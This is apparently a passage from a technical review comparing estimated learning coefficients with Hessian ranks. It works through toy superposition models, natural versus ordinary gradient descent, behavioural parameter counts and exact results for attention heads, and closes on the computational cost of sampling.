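*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest comparison with the Hessian rank. Its network has 12 weights and six biases, and it compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). At several critical points, the columns of W form a regular polygon in the plane.

At the hexagon, rotating the whole figure is the only direction of change that doesn't affect the loss, so 2λ = 18 − 1 = 17. At one kind of pentagon, the sixth output is off, so its column and bias can also change freely. This removes three more directions and leaves 14. At another kind, the sixth output is a positive constant, and those three directions do affect the loss.

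| Critical point | Hessian rank | Exact 2λ | Estimated 2λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output off | 14 | 14 | 15.4 (1.7) |
| Pentagon, sixth output constant | 17 | 17 | 19.8 (2.5) |
| Hexagon | 17 | 17 | 18.1 (1.2) |

All three estimates are too high, and two exceed the number of parameters. The rank is exact here and easier to compute, so sampling only adds noise.

Some paths also escaped to a region with lower loss, which can make λ̂ negative. For the values in the table, Chen and colleagues ran ten paths per critical point and discarded any path with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. This filter removes low values, so it may have raised the averages.

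Sampling is more useful at the squares, where the loss has no single Hessian because its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. At the standard square, the estimate of 2λ was 10.6. At a square where every output is off, the loss is constant nearby, and the estimate was correctly zero.

### Comparisons on trained networks

Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with ordinary and natural gradient descent. Both λ̂ and the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, were higher with natural gradient descent. λ̂ often rose when they switched a network from ordinary to natural gradient descent partway through training, but not when they raised the learning rate of ordinary gradient descent instead.

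The two measures diverged later in training, when λ̂ levelled off and the trace kept falling. This would be expected if curvatures shrink without reaching zero. Halving every curvature halves the trace but leaves λ unchanged, so the trace is not a parameter count, although Saghir and colleagues treat it as a measure of effective dimension.

In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. The training losses mostly fell to zero, so they could not have shown the difference. But neither study provides a known λ or a rank for the same networks, so the results support comparisons between training methods more than the absolute values of λ̂. Muta and Imaizumi compared estimates with Hessian ranks in ReLU networks, but the results were unclear, as described earlier.

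### Counting parameters by behaviour

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, want a count that helps researchers work out what a trained network computes. They see three obstacles to using the learning coefficient λ for this: different functions can have the same average loss, real networks are often not at a minimum of the loss, and in the exact limit, a negligible change in the function counts as a real one.

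They solve the first two problems with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs at weights w and the outputs at the trained weights w*. This loss is zero at w* by definition, even if training stopped early. Using the trained network's outputs as labels, as Matveev and colleagues also do for the Jacobian's rank, makes the Hessian at w* proportional to the Gauss–Newton matrix.

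Suppose a model has one weight t and outputs cos t and sin t on two examples, both labelled 0. The squared error is the same for every t, so the ordinary 2λ is 0. The behavioural count is 1, because changing t changes the predictions.

For the third problem, Bushnaq and colleagues measure the volume V(ε) of weights with behavioural loss below a chosen tolerance ε, and define the effective parameter count as

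N(ε) = 2 d log V(ε) / d log ε

The loss c²w² + w⁴ shows how the count depends on the tolerance ε. For c = 0.1, the count is 0.50 at ε = 1, 0.72 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001. The curvature noticeably affects the count only when ε is near or below c⁴.

How to choose ε is still an open question. One suggestion is to use the variation between networks trained from different random starts. Like the Jacobian's rank, the count depends on which inputs the dataset contains.

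The sampler can measure a smoothed version of this count if the network's own outputs replace the labels and the temperature sets the tolerance. Furman and Lau relabelled their data this way to follow deep linear networks through training. Each time the training loss dropped, λ̂ rose as the network learned a matrix of higher rank.

### Can symmetry replace sampling?

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculate λ exactly for the query and key matrices of one attention head, with the rest of the network frozen. The labels come from a teacher head whose query–key product has rank r. For embedding width d and head size k, they find

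2λ = r(2d − r) + (d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula applies at balanced weights whose unused columns are zero, if every change to the product changes the attention pattern on the data.

| d, k and r | Weights | Weights minus k² | 2λ | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 and 1 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 768, 64 and 32 | 98,304 | 94,208 | 71,424 | 48,128 |
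| 768, 64 and 64 | 98,304 | 94,208 | 94,208 | 94,208 |

The counts agree only when the teacher uses the whole head. In the smallest example, seven directions have curvature and three are flat because of symmetry. The fourth symmetry doesn't move the weights because it acts only on the unused columns, which are zero. The remaining six weights form two groups of three. They affect the loss only through products of a weight from one group with a weight from the other, and together they count as three parameters.

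Varadarajan and colleagues propose their exact values as a test for a sampler, though they did not run one. The values would be useful for testing a sampler on a model with a softmax, but not on a singularity harder than that of a two-layer linear network, because their proof shows that the loss near these weights behaves like the loss of such a network.

### What an estimate adds, and what it costs

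Unlike the Hessian rank, an estimated learning coefficient includes directions in which the loss rises only at higher orders. But it does not identify those directions, and a direction with very weak curvature can contribute as much as one with no curvature. Computing the Gull–MacKay count at the scale γ/(nβ) on the same network would help distinguish these cases, because a well-converged estimate should differ from half that count only where the loss is not quadratic.

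The main advantage of sampling is that it can handle larger networks. It needs only enough memory for a few copies of the weights, while computing an exact rank requires storing the Jacobian. For a network with 100 million weights, one row of the Jacobian takes 800 megabytes in 64-bit precision, and a useful rank would require a great many rows.

The computation required is closer to that of training. At Hitchcock and Hoogland's settings, one estimate processes 25 million examples, or 25 passes through the dataset. They also estimated λ for individual attention heads in a small four-layer transformer, varying only one head's weights at a time. Tracking one head's λ through training took about 15 minutes on a machine-learning chip, compared with about an hour to train the whole model. They repeated this for several step sizes because, without a known value of λ, they couldn't tell which step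 size was right.
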